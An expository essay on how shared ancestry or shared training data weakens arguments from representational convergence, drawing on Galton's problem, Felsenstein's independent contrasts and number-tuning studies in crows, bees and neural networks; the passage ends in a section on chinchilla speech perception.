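# Shared ancestry and shared training data as confounds in arguments from representational convergence

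## Why agreement between related observers is weaker evidence

Representational convergence happens when separately formed systems, such as animals of different species or AI models trained by different teams, come to treat the same things as similar and the same things as different. Some philosophers and scientists argue from this that if many observers arrive at the same category, the category probably belongs to the world and is more than a habit of the observers. Philosophers call such a category a natural kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* describes as a grouping that does not depend on humans. The chemical elements are the standard example. For AI, the best-known version of the argument is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that different models are moving towards one shared representation of reality.

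A representation is an internal state that stands for something outside the system. In an animal it is a pattern of activity across neurons, and in an AI model it is a long list of numbers. Researchers cannot match two such states piece by piece, because a crow's neurons do not line up with a monkey's, and the 500th number in one model has no counterpart in another. They therefore compare similarity structure, meaning which things a system represents as close together and which as far apart. If two models both place sparrows near robins and far from trout, they agree on those similarities, even if they store them differently.

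Such agreement has two broad possible explanations. On the world-driven explanation, the systems agree because the structure of the world favours one way of representing it. For example, sparrows and robins share anatomy and habits, so a system that has to predict what birds do will tend to group them. On the provenance-driven explanation, the systems agree because they share a source, such as an ancestor, a design or a body of training data. The shared source is then a confound, meaning that it could produce the agreement without the cause that the argument is meant to establish. Similarly, five newspapers that print the same casualty figure count as one source if they all copied it from a single agency report instead of each sending a reporter to count.

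### Quine on innate similarity

The two explanations are rivals, but they can also work together, as the American philosopher W. V. Quine showed in the essay "Natural Kinds" (1969). Quine held that "a standard of similarity is in some sense innate" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Natural kind*). His evidence came from ordinary animal training, where an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If the animal had no prior sense of which qualities are more alike, every new stimulus would seem equally similar to the red circle, and the animal could never form a habit.

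In an extract in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine gave natural selection as his reason for thinking that an innate standard of similarity is related to how the world is arranged. A bird that falls sick after eating one red berry and then avoids other red berries has made a small induction, which relies on its sense that red berries are alike. Where redness does go with poison, birds with that sense of similarity leave more descendants. Quine concluded that, to the extent that the innate standard fits the regularities of nature, it is presumably a product of selection. The innate standard is only a starting point. People's standards of similarity shift and multiply as they grow up, and science eventually supplies others that depend on theory, such as the one zoologists use to group whales with cows even though whales look like fish.

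On this account, inheritance carries information about the world. Two related species may share a similarity space (the layout of qualities that makes some things near and others far) because a common ancestor had it, but selection shaped that ancestor's space through contact with berries and predators. The world therefore still helps explain a category that both species inherited, but there were fewer separate occasions on which the world could shape it than if each species had developed it independently.

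Still, natural selection is only a rough guide to truth. It rewards leaving offspring, and a category can help with that even if it groups things that have little in common. A bird that avoids every striped insect misses many harmless hoverflies but escapes some wasp stings, which may leave it better off overall. Quine also made only a modest claim about how much of our sorting is objective. In a note that Hubálek (2025) quotes, he wrote, "Relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds". The same note goes on to describe similarity as something we project on the world from our associations, which is hard to reconcile with the first remark. If the first remark is right, agreement among animals could show that some things are more alike than others, but not that there are sharp natural boundaries around any of them.

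### How much five observers are worth

A numerical example helps show how a shared source weakens the evidence from agreement. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose a lineage (a single line of descent) has a 0.9 probability of acquiring some category if the structure of the world pushes towards it, and a 0.3 probability if it doesn't, because a quirk of the lineage's senses or diet might still produce the category. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for others. One lineage with the category gives a ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3.

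If five lineages acquired the category independently, their probabilities multiply:

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 3^5 = 243

Now suppose that all five inherited the category from one ancestor and that inheritance never fails. The only uncertain event is whether the ancestor acquired the category, so the probability of seeing it in all five is 0.9 on one hypothesis and 0.3 on the other, a ratio of 3. Someone who began at odds of 10 to 1 against the world-driven explanation, a probability of about 9%, should move to about 96% after five independent cases but only to about 23% after five inherited ones.

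Most real cases lie between these extremes, since lineages and AI models usually share part of their history and differ in the rest. The effective number of independent cases is the number of fully independent cases that would carry as much information as a set of related ones. For n cases, each with correlation r to every other, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula for the effective number of measurements comes from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average is likely to vary. With n independent measurements of variance s², the average has variance s²/n. A correlation of r between every pair raises this to s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the count of independent measurements that would give the same variance, which is n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

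| Number of cases | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Twenty models with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 thus count as about 1.9 models. Adding more models with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 when r is 0.5. Twenty models correlated at 0.1 provide more evidence than a thousand correlated at 0.5, so a researcher who can add one more model should usually look for one with a different origin.

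In this formula, r is the correlation that the shared source would produce by itself, in features the world does not determine. It is easily confused with the observed agreement. If twenty models agreed perfectly because the world left them no alternative, setting r = 1 would reduce them to a single case, and the world-driven explanation would lose support for having made a correct prediction. Estimating r takes outside knowledge, such as a family tree or a record of the training data. The formula also treats every pair as equally related, whereas real families have tight clusters of near-copies and a few distant relatives.

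### Galton's problem and Felsenstein's remedy

Anthropologists ran into this difficulty long before anyone compared neural networks. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), the English anthropologist Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of roughly 350 peoples and looked for customs that occurred together more often than chance would allow. For example, naming a parent after the child ("father of Mary") coincided 22 times with husbands living with their wives' families, where chance might have produced eleven. Tylor hoped to infer from such patterns causes that act on all of humanity.

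The statistician Francis Galton replied in the same volume, in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*. *Parasites and politics* paraphrases his objection as saying that customs from a common source are copies of one original and cannot be treated as independent outcomes of a cause. If half of those 22 peoples descended from one community that already had both customs, that half should count as one case, and the surplus over chance might vanish. This became known as Galton's problem.

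Choosing societies that are only distantly related does not solve the problem. Anthropologists built a standard sample on that principle, but *Identifying post-marital residence patterns in prehistory* notes that even in samples designed to avoid relatedness, ignoring it raises the rates of false alarms and missed effects.

The standard statement of this problem in biology is Joseph Felsenstein's *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985). A phylogeny is a family tree of species. Felsenstein imagined a biologist who plots brain size against body size for eight species and fits a line. The usual statistics treat the species as eight independent points. If the species are really four pairs of close relatives, there are little more than four independent points, and the test will give a significant result far too often.

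In a more extreme example, Felsenstein simulated two traits drifting randomly and independently along a tree of 40 species, split into two groups of 20 close relatives. An ordinary regression found a significant relationship between the traits, although there was none within either group. This happened because the two groups had drifted apart, and a straight line can always be drawn through two points. The number of independent data points was closer to 3 than to 40. Choosing species at random would not have helped. If two species each give rise to 100 near-identical daughter species, a random sample of 50 from those 200 is still effectively a sample of two.

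Felsenstein's remedy was to stop comparing species and compare differences between them. Suppose a trait drifts at random, with a variance that grows in proportion to the length of each branch of the tree. The difference between two sister species then depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between any other pair of sisters. The method, known as independent contrasts, runs as follows:

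1. Take two neighbouring species at the tips of the tree and subtract one trait value from the other. Divide the result by its expected standard deviation, so that old and recent splits are on the same scale.
2. Replace the pair with an estimate of their ancestor, an average that gives more weight to the species on the shorter branch.
3. Lengthen the branch leading to that ancestor a little, to allow for the error in the estimate.
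4. Repeat until one value remains.

A tree of n species yields n − 1 contrasts. The biologist can then test whether contrasts in brain size correlate with contrasts in body size. In the example of 40 species, 38 of the 39 contrasts are within the two groups, where the traits are unrelated, and only one reflects the difference between the groups.

To correct for shared ancestry, a biologist has to know the evolutionary tree, its branch lengths and roughly how the trait changes. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019), in *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology*, recall that reviewers of the manuscript doubted whether good enough trees would ever exist. DNA sequencing has largely removed that worry, but models of how traits change are still much harder to check. Huey and colleagues also describe how physiologists were misled because they didn't know enough about a species' relatives.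 The physiologists thought several capacities of the Galápagos marine iguana were adaptations to diving, but other researchers found many of the same capacities in iguanas that do not dive.

Felsenstein made an exception for traits that respond almost immediately to selection in the current environment. Ancestry has no lasting effect on such traits, so related species count as separate cases. Huey and colleagues report that most data sets do show an effect of ancestry. Categories that each animal learns for itself may be closer to this exception than bones are, though animals also inherit the brains and senses they learn with.

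Contrasts are also of limited use for arguments from convergence, because they depend on variation between species. If every species in a sample has the category, every contrast is zero, and the agreement cannot be analysed with this method or with later ones such as phylogenetic regression. Researchers therefore need to find species that lack the category, or species whose surroundings differ in the respect that is supposed to produce it.

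### What counts as a separate origin

To count independent cases, we need a way to tell copies from rediscoveries. Biologists call a likeness that species inherited from a common ancestor a homology. They call a likeness that arose separately in different lineages homoplasy or convergent evolution. The philosophers Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025) stress in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* that similarity alone cannot distinguish the two, since common ancestry and separate evolution both produce it. Distinguishing them requires evidence about where the trait sits on the family tree.

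The eye shows how hard that decision can be. Humans and octopuses both have camera eyes, in which a single lens projects an image onto a retina. Mallatt and Feinberg (2021), in *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, describe the two as remarkably alike considering that they evolved independently. They explain the likeness by the physics of light, since many of the shared features of lens and chamber reduce spherical aberration, which blurs the image. This is among the strongest world-driven explanations, but even here more than one solution is possible. Insects have compound eyes, whose many small lenses give up some sharpness for a wider view and better detection of movement.

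The separate origins of eyes look less independent at the molecular level. A biology textbook from Macmillan cites an estimate that light perception evolved independently 40 to 60 times, but it also notes that all light-detecting cells use the same kind of molecule, a derivative of vitamin A joined to a protein called opsin, which suggests that a common ancestor already had it. The gene Pax6 also suggests common ancestry. It helps start eye development in animals as distantly related as insects and vertebrates, and when experimenters switch it on in the wrong part of the body, an extra eye can grow there. The Swiss biologist Walter Gehring called it a master control gene and argued that all eyes go back to a single prototype.

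Many biologists now think this view is too simple. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims point out that evolution can reuse an old regulatory gene for a new function, so finding the same gene in two organs does not prove that the organs descend from a single ancestral organ. Opsins also have a mixed history. According to the New York Academy of Sciences, vertebrate eyes rely on one family of opsins and the eyes of insects and squid rely on another, but humans also make the second family. Most likely, the common ancestor had both families, and different lineages came to use different ones in their eyes.

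This situation, in which animals build separately evolved structures with the same inherited genes or cell types, is called deep homology. According to the University of Wisconsin, Shubin, Tabin and Carroll coined the term in 1997. *Deep homology and the origins of evolutionary novelty* (Shubin, Tabin and Carroll, 2009) asks whether new anatomical structures arise from scratch or from older ones. For the eye, the answer depends on the part, because the camera design arose at least twice but opsin already existed.

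Categories can have the same mixed ancestry. Two species might each arrive at a category separately, using types of neuron that both inherited. Two AI models might learn it from different pictures but share a design, and with it an inductive bias, which is a learning system's tendency, before it sees any data, to learn some things rather than others. The category then has separate origins, but each is weaker evidence. Suppose the shared parts make the category fairly likely whatever the world is like, so that the 0.3 in the earlier calculation becomes 0.6. Each lineage now gives a ratio of 1.5, and five of them together give about 7.6 instead of 243.

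### Inherited does not mean untrue

Common ancestry reduces the number of independent confirmations of an inherited category, but it is not evidence that the category is false. In the calculation with five descendants, the ratio was still 3, which weakly favours the world-driven explanation.

Agreement inherited from a single origin can still be good evidence if the lineages could have lost the trait. The earlier calculation assumed that inheritance never fails, but over hundreds of millions of years lineages do lose traits, and they lose useless ones more readily than useful ones. Suppose each of the five lineages keeps the category with probability 0.95 if the category tracks something real and 0.5 if it does not. If the losses are independent and no lineage regains what it lost, the ratio rises from 3 to 3 × (0.95/0.5)^5, or about 74.

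The strength of this evidence depends on whether the lineages could have lost the trait. A category might persist because it is a by-product of wiring that the animal needs for something else. It would then be equally likely to persist whether or not it tracked anything, and the ratio would fall back to 3. To find out whether a trait can be lost, we can look at lineages in which it stopped being useful. Fish that colonised dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes, so the fact that nearly all fish in lit water have kept theirs is good evidence that there is something there to see.

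## Number in crows, monkeys and bees

Number is a useful category for testing arguments from convergence because some of the animals that respond to it are very distantly related. Birds and mammals diverged about 320 million years ago, and *Evolutionary cognition* (Bownds, 2018) puts the last common ancestor of humans and honeybees at more than 600 million years ago. Researchers in this field study numerosity, the number of items in a set. Animals estimate it without number words, so a crow that can tell three dots from four is not counting as a child does.

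### Neurons tuned to number

Andreas Nieder, a neurobiologist at the University of Tübingen, had found neurons that respond to particular numbers in the prefrontal and parietal cortex of monkeys. Birds have no six-layered cortex, so in *Neurons selective to the number of visual items in the corvid songbird* (2015), Ditz and Nieder looked for such neurons in two hand-raised carrion crows. In each trial, a crow saw a display of one to five dots, waited a second and saw another display. It had learned to peck the second display only if the number of dots matched.

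Five dots usually cover more of the screen than two and have a greater total circumference, so a crow could do well at this task by judging area or circumference. Ditz and Nieder therefore varied the size and position of the dots and added control displays. Some controls had the same total area and density for every number, some had the same total circumference, and some had the dots in a line. The crows chose correctly in 74% and 78% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and they did about equally well on the controls.

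Meanwhile the researchers recorded 499 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a forebrain area that neuroscientists compare to the primate prefrontal cortex. Of these, 98 (20%) changed their firing with the number of dots, whatever the dots looked like. Each fired most for one number, its preferred number, and progressively less for numbers further from it. When a crow made a mistake, firing for the preferred number averaged 71% of its level on correct trials, which suggests that the crow's judgement depended on these neurons.

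Neuroscientists call this arrangement a labelled-line code, because each number has its own neurons. Ditz and Nieder found labelled lines in crows as well as in monkeys, which is informative because a brain could instead use a summation code, in which neurons fire steadily more (or steadily less) as the number grows.

In both animals the tuning also widens as the preferred number rises. A simple description is that each neuron has a bell-shaped response on a logarithmic scale. If p is the preferred number and σ is the width of the bell, the response to n dots, as a share of the maximum, is

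exp(−(ln n − ln p)² / 2σ²)

With σ = 0.5, a neuron that prefers one dot responds to two dots at 38% of its maximum, while a neuron that prefers four dots responds to five at 91%. An animal that relies on such neurons should rarely confuse one with two but often confuse four with five. Both the crows' and monkeys' errors fit this pattern. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes the same kind of tuning in single neurons of the human medial temporal lobe.

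There is better evidence that the scale is compressed than that it is exactly logarithmic. When Ditz and Nieder fitted symmetric curves to the crow neurons' responses, the average fit (where 1 is perfect) was 0.78 on a logarithmic scale, 0.78 on a scale close to the cube root and 0.75 on a linear scale. The range from one to five is too narrow to distinguish these scales well.

Logarithmic compression also occurs in sensation. The Weber–Fechner law states that S = k log(I), where S is the strength of a sensation, I is the intensity of the stimulus and k is a constant. Ditz and Nieder take this similarity as a sign that number and sensory quantities share a coding scheme in both birds and primates. If so, the compressed scale mostly reflects how neurons handle quantities in general and adds little to the case that number itself is a natural category.

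### Crows without number training

Nieder's group had trained both the crows and the monkeys to match numbers of dots, so the animals had something in common that did not come from evolution. The training could have created the number neurons and, because it was similar for both species, could also have made those neurons similar.

Wagener, Loconsole and colleagues tested this in *Neurons in the Endbrain of Numerically Naive Crows Spontaneously Encode Visual Numerosity* (2018) by training two other crows to match dots by colour. The displays still contained one to five dots, but number was irrelevant to the task. The crows matched colours correctly in 95% and 99% of trials. In occasional trials all the dots were black, so only number could guide a choice, and both crows scored 52%, no better than guessing.

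Even so, 48 of the 403 neurons recorded in the NCL (12%) responded selectively to number. In shuffled data, the same analysis picked out only about 1%. The share was close to the 13% and 14% that Nieder's group had found in the parietal and prefrontal cortex of untrained monkeys. It was lower than the 20% in number-trained crows, but tuning width did not differ. Training apparently makes more neurons selective for number without changing how they represent it.

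The method of analysis is another possible shared source, since researchers who look for a peak in every neuron's response will find some peaks. The shuffled data are evidence against this, and so is a recording from a different part of the crow brain. Ditz, Kupferman and Nieder (2018), in *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories*, found hardly any number neurons in the hippocampus of crows performing the number task, although the NCL of the same birds had many.

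Wagener and colleagues accept that visual experience might still have produced the tuning, since the colour-trained crows had spent their lives looking at groups of objects. They think the tuning is more likely inborn, partly because domestic chicks can discriminate numbers within hours of hatching.

### Honeybees and other visual cues

A honeybee's brain is tiny and has no forebrain like that of a bird or mammal, so evidence of number in bees would extend the convergence to a very different kind of brain. Gross, Pahl and colleagues (2009), in *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, trained bees to match patterns by how many elements they contained. The bees could tell two from three, and then three from four without further training. They could not tell four from five or six, or five from six.

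Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees*, tested whether bees could order zero relative to other numbers. They trained individual bees with displays of one to six shapes. Some bees got sugar water for choosing the display with fewer shapes and bitter quinine for choosing the one with more, while others learned the opposite rule. In a later test without rewards, bees trained to choose fewer shapes chose a blank display over a single shape 63% of the time, according to *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals* in Science News. Howard and colleagues concluded that bees order zero below one, as some primates and preschool children do.

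The bee researcher Clint Perry suggested a simpler explanation to Smithsonian Magazine, that the bees had learned how often each kind of display was rewarded. If a bee trained to choose "fewer" sees every pairing of one, two, three and four shapes, one shape is the right choice in all of its pairings, two shapes in two-thirds, three in one-third and four in none. The bee could do well by choosing whichever display had been rewarded more often, without comparing numbers. This explanation works less well for a blank display the bee has never seen, because the blank has no reward history.

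A different objection does explain a preference for unfamiliar blanks. MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, examined the displays from the zero experiment. The total black area was the same in all of them, but three other properties tended to increase with number:

- edge length, the combined length of the shapes' outlines;
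- convex hull, the smallest region without dents that encloses all the shapes;
- spatial frequency, roughly how often light and dark alternate across the image.

MaBouDi and colleagues trained 20 bees, half to choose displays with more shapes and half to choose displays with fewer. In these displays, the correlation with number was 0.93 for edge length and 0.92 for spatial frequency, so a bee could have used either cue almost as well as number. The researchers then separated number from the other cues.

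| Test | Choices that followed number | Choices that followed the other cues |
|---|---|---|
| Number and cues point the same way | 71% | 71% |
| Two shapes in every display, cues differ | not applicable | 67.5% |
| Two shapes against three, cues point the opposite way | 37% | 63% |

A bee using number would have had no preference in the second test. In the third, bees trained to choose the larger number of shapes preferred two shapes with more edge to three with less.

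MaBouDi and colleagues also built a model with nine neurons and no representation of number. Seven sensory neurons each respond most to a particular level of spatial frequency. They feed a decision neuron, and a ninth neuron signals reward and adjusts the connections. If the model is rewarded for choosing fewer shapes, it strengthens the connections from neurons that respond to low spatial frequency. A blank display has a spatial frequency of zero, which excites those neurons strongly, so the model chooses the blank. The model reproduced the main results of the zero experiment this way.

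Howard's group first defended the original conclusion by pointing to the thousands of patterns they had used and to their controls for area, density, arrangement and convex hull, according to *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*. In *Stimuli that fit*, Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026), including Howard, argued that earlier analyses had left out the low spatial frequencies that bee vision depends on. They recalculated the displays with those frequencies included and concluded that spatial frequency does not drive the bees' choices. Zanon said in Monash University's *Bees pass the maths test* that what remains is "actual sensitivity to number".

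The recalculation weakens the nine-neuron model, which uses only spatial frequency. It explains less of the behaviour of MaBouDi's bees, because edge length and convex hull also opposed number in the third test, and most choices went against number. Those bees may have known both the number and the other cues but given the other cues more weight, since the test measures only which they follow when the two conflict.

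Another experiment avoids part of the problem by showing the bee two identical displays, so that no difference between them can guide its choice. *An insect brain organizes numbers on a left-to-right mental number line* reports that when bees trained on one number saw a different number on both the left and the right, the side they preferred depended on the number they had learned. However, the bees must still have compared what they saw with what they remembered, and the remembered quantity could have been edge length instead of number. The same paper describes bees that related larger numbers to larger sizes, which would make sense if they represent number and size on one scale of magnitude.

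None of these bee experiments recorded from neurons, so nobody can compare the bees' tuning with the crows'. If the bees judged edge length rather than number, they and the crows would share only the experimenter's description of the task. The bee results therefore weakly support convergence on number, though they may support convergence on "more" and "less".

The same objection applies to some of the vertebrate evidence. Ditz and Nieder controlled for area, density and circumference but not spatial frequency, and MaBouDi and colleagues could not find a recent number study that controlled for it. They also cite an experiment in which irrelevant visual cues accounted for half of the variation in adult humans' performance. There is better evidence for vertebrates, though. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* describes crow neurons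 that respond to the same number whether the items appear together or one after another, which an array's outline or spatial frequency cannot explain. Monkeys have also matched a mixed series of shapes and tones to a display with the same total number of squares.

### Whether birds and mammals inherited the same circuits

The pallium is the outer mantle of the forebrain. In mammals most of it forms the cortex, whose neurons lie in layers, while in birds most of it consists of dense clusters of neurons. Ditz and Nieder concluded from this contrast that the labelled-line code for number had evolved at least twice, and suggested that this code might be computationally better than the alternatives. They also raised the possibility that birds and mammals inherited a small circuit from their common ancestor and that this circuit gives rise to the code in both.

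Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, later found support for an inherited circuit. They passed polarised light through thin slices of brain to map the direction of nerve fibres, and used tracers to follow individual connections. In pigeons and barn owls, the sensory parts of the pallium contained repeated circuits arranged in columns, with other connections running across them like the layers of a cortex. They thought an ancient version of this circuit probably existed in the common ancestor of birds and mammals, and that both lineages kept and modified it.

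The crows' number neurons are in the NCL, which does not seem to share this architecture. In *The conscious crow*, Güntürkün (2021), who helped discover the cortex-like arrangement, describes it as limited to sensory areas. But these areas send information to the NCL, and number coding may begin in them. *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, published in August 2026, reports a representation of number in a visual area of the pigeon pallium. An inherited sensory circuit could therefore contribute to number tuning in the NCL even if the NCL is new.

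The case for separate evolution comes mainly from studies of how these brains develop. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) compared chicks, geckos and mice (amniotes are the group that includes mammals, birds and reptiles). They labelled neurons by when they formed and measured which genes were active in individual cells. They report that the neurons of the sensory circuits form at different times and in different brain regions in each species, and that the development of the circuits' excitatory neurons diverges early. If the circuits were homologous, one would expect corresponding neurons to form in corresponding places and in a similar order.

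Zaremba and colleagues published a related study of bird cell types in *Science* at the same time. In a statement from Achucarro, the Basque neuroscience institute where some of Rueda-Alaña's team work, Fernando García-Moreno said that most excitatory neurons had evolved in new and different ways in each species. But some bird neurons have patterns of gene activity like those of mammalian neurons in the hippocampus and the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex (Labroots, 2025).

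A third line of evidence is where each structure begins in the embryo. The dorsal ventricular ridge is a large part of the pallium in birds and reptiles. Many biologists once thought it might correspond to the mammalian cortex because the two have similar connections and functions. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon and deep homology* explains that this is now doubtful because the cortex grows from the dorsal part of the embryonic pallium and the ridge from a ventral part.

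The similarity of the adult circuits in birds and mammals doesn't settle whether they evolved separately, and neither does the difference in their development. Separate lineages can evolve similar circuits, but development can also change over hundreds of millions of years while the adult structure stays much the same. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, from September 2026, still calls the correspondence between parts of the pallium a long-standing debate. The new developmental evidence favours separate evolution of the sensory circuits, at least in their excitatory neurons, but these circuits clearly evolved from a pallium that birds and mammals inherited from their common ancestor.

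The lack of layers in a bird's pallium also doesn't show that it computes differently from a mammal's cortex. Layers may matter little even in mammals. The reeler mouse has a mutation that scatters the neurons of its cortex, so that in some areas the layers disappear. Guy and Staiger (2017), in *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers*, report that its neurons still form their usual connections, and that the mouse sees and learns almost normally despite severe problems with movement. A brain can evidently keep its circuits without its layers, so a crow's brain could work in much the same way as a monkey's even though it looks very different.

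The large-scale wiring is similar too. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues, 2013) combines four decades of tracing studies into a map of 344 connections among 52 regions of the pigeon forebrain. Like the cortex of cats and macaques, the pigeon forebrain consists of clusters of closely connected regions linked by a central core of a few hubs, which includes the NCL. But such a plan could arise without common ancestry. Mallatt and Feinberg point out that long connections use energy, and that computer simulations which minimise this energy use also produce clusters. Birds and mammals might therefore share the plan because it saves energy, which has nothing to do with number.

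The ability to discriminate numbers may also be older than either forebrain. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* lists mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish among the animals that have it. When every major branch of a family tree has a trait, a single early origin is often a simpler explanation than many separate ones. The common ancestor of birds and mammals may well have preferred the larger of two groups of prey, even though it had neither a neocortex nor an NCL. The number neurons in these two structures would then be separately evolved mechanisms for an inherited ability.

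For these reasons, crows and monkeys count as more than one case but probably fewer than two. With the invented probabilities used earlier, the likelihood ratio is 9 if the two lineages are fully independent, but only 2.25 if both built on the same inherited parts.

### Mushroom bodies and the insect brain

Shared ancestry may be a confound even for bees, whose lineage split from ours much earlier, because some biologists think the insect brain shares an ancestral structure with ours. Insects have paired brain centres called mushroom bodies, which are important for learning and memory, and some worms have structures of the same name. In *Profiling by Image Registration Reveals Common Origin of Annelid Mushroom Bodies and Vertebrate Pallium* (2010), Tomer, Denes and colleagues aligned images of many larvae of the marine ragworm *Platynereis* to find out which genes were active together in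 the same cells. The region that becomes the worm's mushroom bodies had a combination of active genes much like that of the developing vertebrate pallium. Tomer and colleagues concluded that both descend from a centre for processing sensory information, probably mainly smell, in the common ancestor of worms, insects and vertebrates.

Mallatt and Feinberg hold instead that the common ancestor of vertebrates and arthropods (the group that includes insects) had no brain. On their account, arthropods evolved mushroom bodies and vertebrates evolved memory regions separately, because an animal that moves around and learns from experience needs somewhere to store memories. Shared gene activity does not refute this, because lineages can reuse an old regulatory gene for a new organ, as happened with the eye, although reuse explains a single shared gene more easily than a whole combination. The comparison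 between vertebrates and insects also runs through worms, so it requires the mushroom bodies of worms and insects to be homologous as well.

Even if Tomer and colleagues are right, the lineages would have inherited only a patch of cells for combining sensory signals. That would be deep homology, but much less than an inherited sense of number. There is also little reason to think that bees use their mushroom bodies for the number task, since MaBouDi's model could perform it with a few visual neurons and a decision neuron. For this comparison, uncertainty about what the bees were judging is a bigger problem than shared ancestry.

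### Number tuning in artificial networks

Experiments on artificial neural networks suggest a third explanation for number tuning, besides inheritance and separate evolution under environmental pressure. The tuning might arise in almost any layered network that processes images, whether or not number is useful to it.

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network designed for visual object recognition*, trained a convolutional network to name the objects in photographs. Such a network applies the same small filters across the whole image and passes the results through a series of layers. Its training did not reward judging number. When the researchers showed it dot displays like those used with monkeys, about 10% of the units in its final image-processing layer were number-selective. Each responded most strongly to one number, and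 the tuning widened with number on a roughly logarithmic scale. Wang and Varma, in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, also describe research in which models trained to classify images came to represent numbers much as human adults do.

The network might have learned about number indirectly from the photographs, since they contain groups of things. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, removed that possibility by using an untrained network with random connection strengths. Number-tuned units appeared anyway. The researchers traced them to combinations of simpler units, some of which became more active as the number of dots rose and some less.

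A simplified example shows how such a combination can produce a preferred number. Units in these networks add up their inputs and output zero if the total is negative. With random connections, some units get mostly positive input from each dot, so their activity rises with the number of dots once that number passes a threshold. Others get mostly negative input, so their activity falls as dots are added until it reaches zero. Suppose a unit in the next layer has a baseline activity of 3 and is inhibited by one unit of each kind.

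| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A, which rises with number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit B, which falls with number | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-layer unit: 3 − A − B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The next-layer unit is now tuned to three, although neither of its inputs is tuned to three and no learning has taken place. Other random combinations will produce units tuned to other numbers. Units tuned to the smallest or largest number should be the most common, because a steadily falling or rising input is enough to produce them.

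The data from trained crows have this shape, with 29% of number neurons preferring one, 31% preferring five and only 8% preferring three. This is suggestive, but Wagener and colleagues give another explanation for the excess at five. The displays showed at most five items, so neurons tuned to six or seven would also have responded most to five.

If random networks readily produce number tuning, finding it in two lineages is weak evidence that the world favours number as a category, even if the lineages are entirely separate. Suppose a layered visual system has a 0.85 probability of containing number-tuned neurons when number is useless to the animal, and a 0.9 probability when it is useful. Finding such neurons in two independent lineages then gives a likelihood ratio of (0.9/0.85)², or about 1.12, which is almost no evidence. The confound is an inductive bias that the systems share because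 they are layered networks, and separate ancestry does not remove it.

Engineers modelled convolutional networks loosely on the visual cortex of mammals, so a likeness between such a network and a monkey may partly reflect that borrowing. Testing which network designs fail to produce number tuning would be more informative. If number tuning appears in random networks of many different designs, it is close to a general property of layered processing. If it depends on features borrowed from the cortex, crows and monkeys may have it because their visual systems share those features, and it again matters whether they inherited them from a common ancestor.

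Random wiring also doesn't explain why animals use number neurons, since a tuned unit in an untrained network affects behaviour only if a later stage uses its output. In number-trained crows, these neurons fired more weakly when the crows made mistakes, and the share of number neurons was 20%, compared with 12% in crows without that training, so animals evidently can use such neurons. Many animals also choose the larger of two sets of food without any training. Layered processing could easily supply the tuned neurons in each lineage, and selection or learning could then favour the animals that used them, because a larger group of berries usually provides more food.

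## Colour and speech sounds, where categories may follow the sense organs

An animal can sort only what its sense organs pick up, so two species with similar ears or eyes may end up with similar categories regardless of how their brains process the signals. Speech sounds and colours are the best-studied examples.

### Chinchillas and the boundary between "da" and "ta"

The syllables "da" and "ta" differ mainly in timing. In both, the speaker blocks the air with the tongue and then releases it in a small burst. The vocal cords start vibrating almost at once in "da" but several hundredths of a second later in "ta". Phoneticians call the delay between the release and the vibration the voice onset time.

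If a researcher synthesises a series of syllables in which the delay grows in equal steps, English speakers hear "da" switch abruptly to "ta". They are good at telling apart two syllables on opposite sides of the switch, but poor at it when two equally different syllables are on the same side. Kuhl (1989), in *On Babies, Birds, Modules, and Mechanisms*, reports that researchers found this pattern, called categorical perception, in one-month-old infants in 1971, which suggested that people are born with a mechanism specialised for speech.

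Patricia Kuhl and James Miller tested that idea in 1975 on chinchillas, South American rodents that hear much the same range of pitches as people. They trained the animals to respond differently to the two ends of the series, with delays of 0 and 80 milliseconds (ms). Then they mixed in the syllables with delays from 10 to 70 ms. On those trials the chinchilla got the feedback for a correct answer whichever way it responded, so the feedback could not teach it where to put the boundary.

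The chinchillas switched at 33.3 ms and English-speaking adults at 35.2 ms. Kuhl and Miller later repeated the experiment with two other pairs of consonants, and the species did not differ significantly on any pair.

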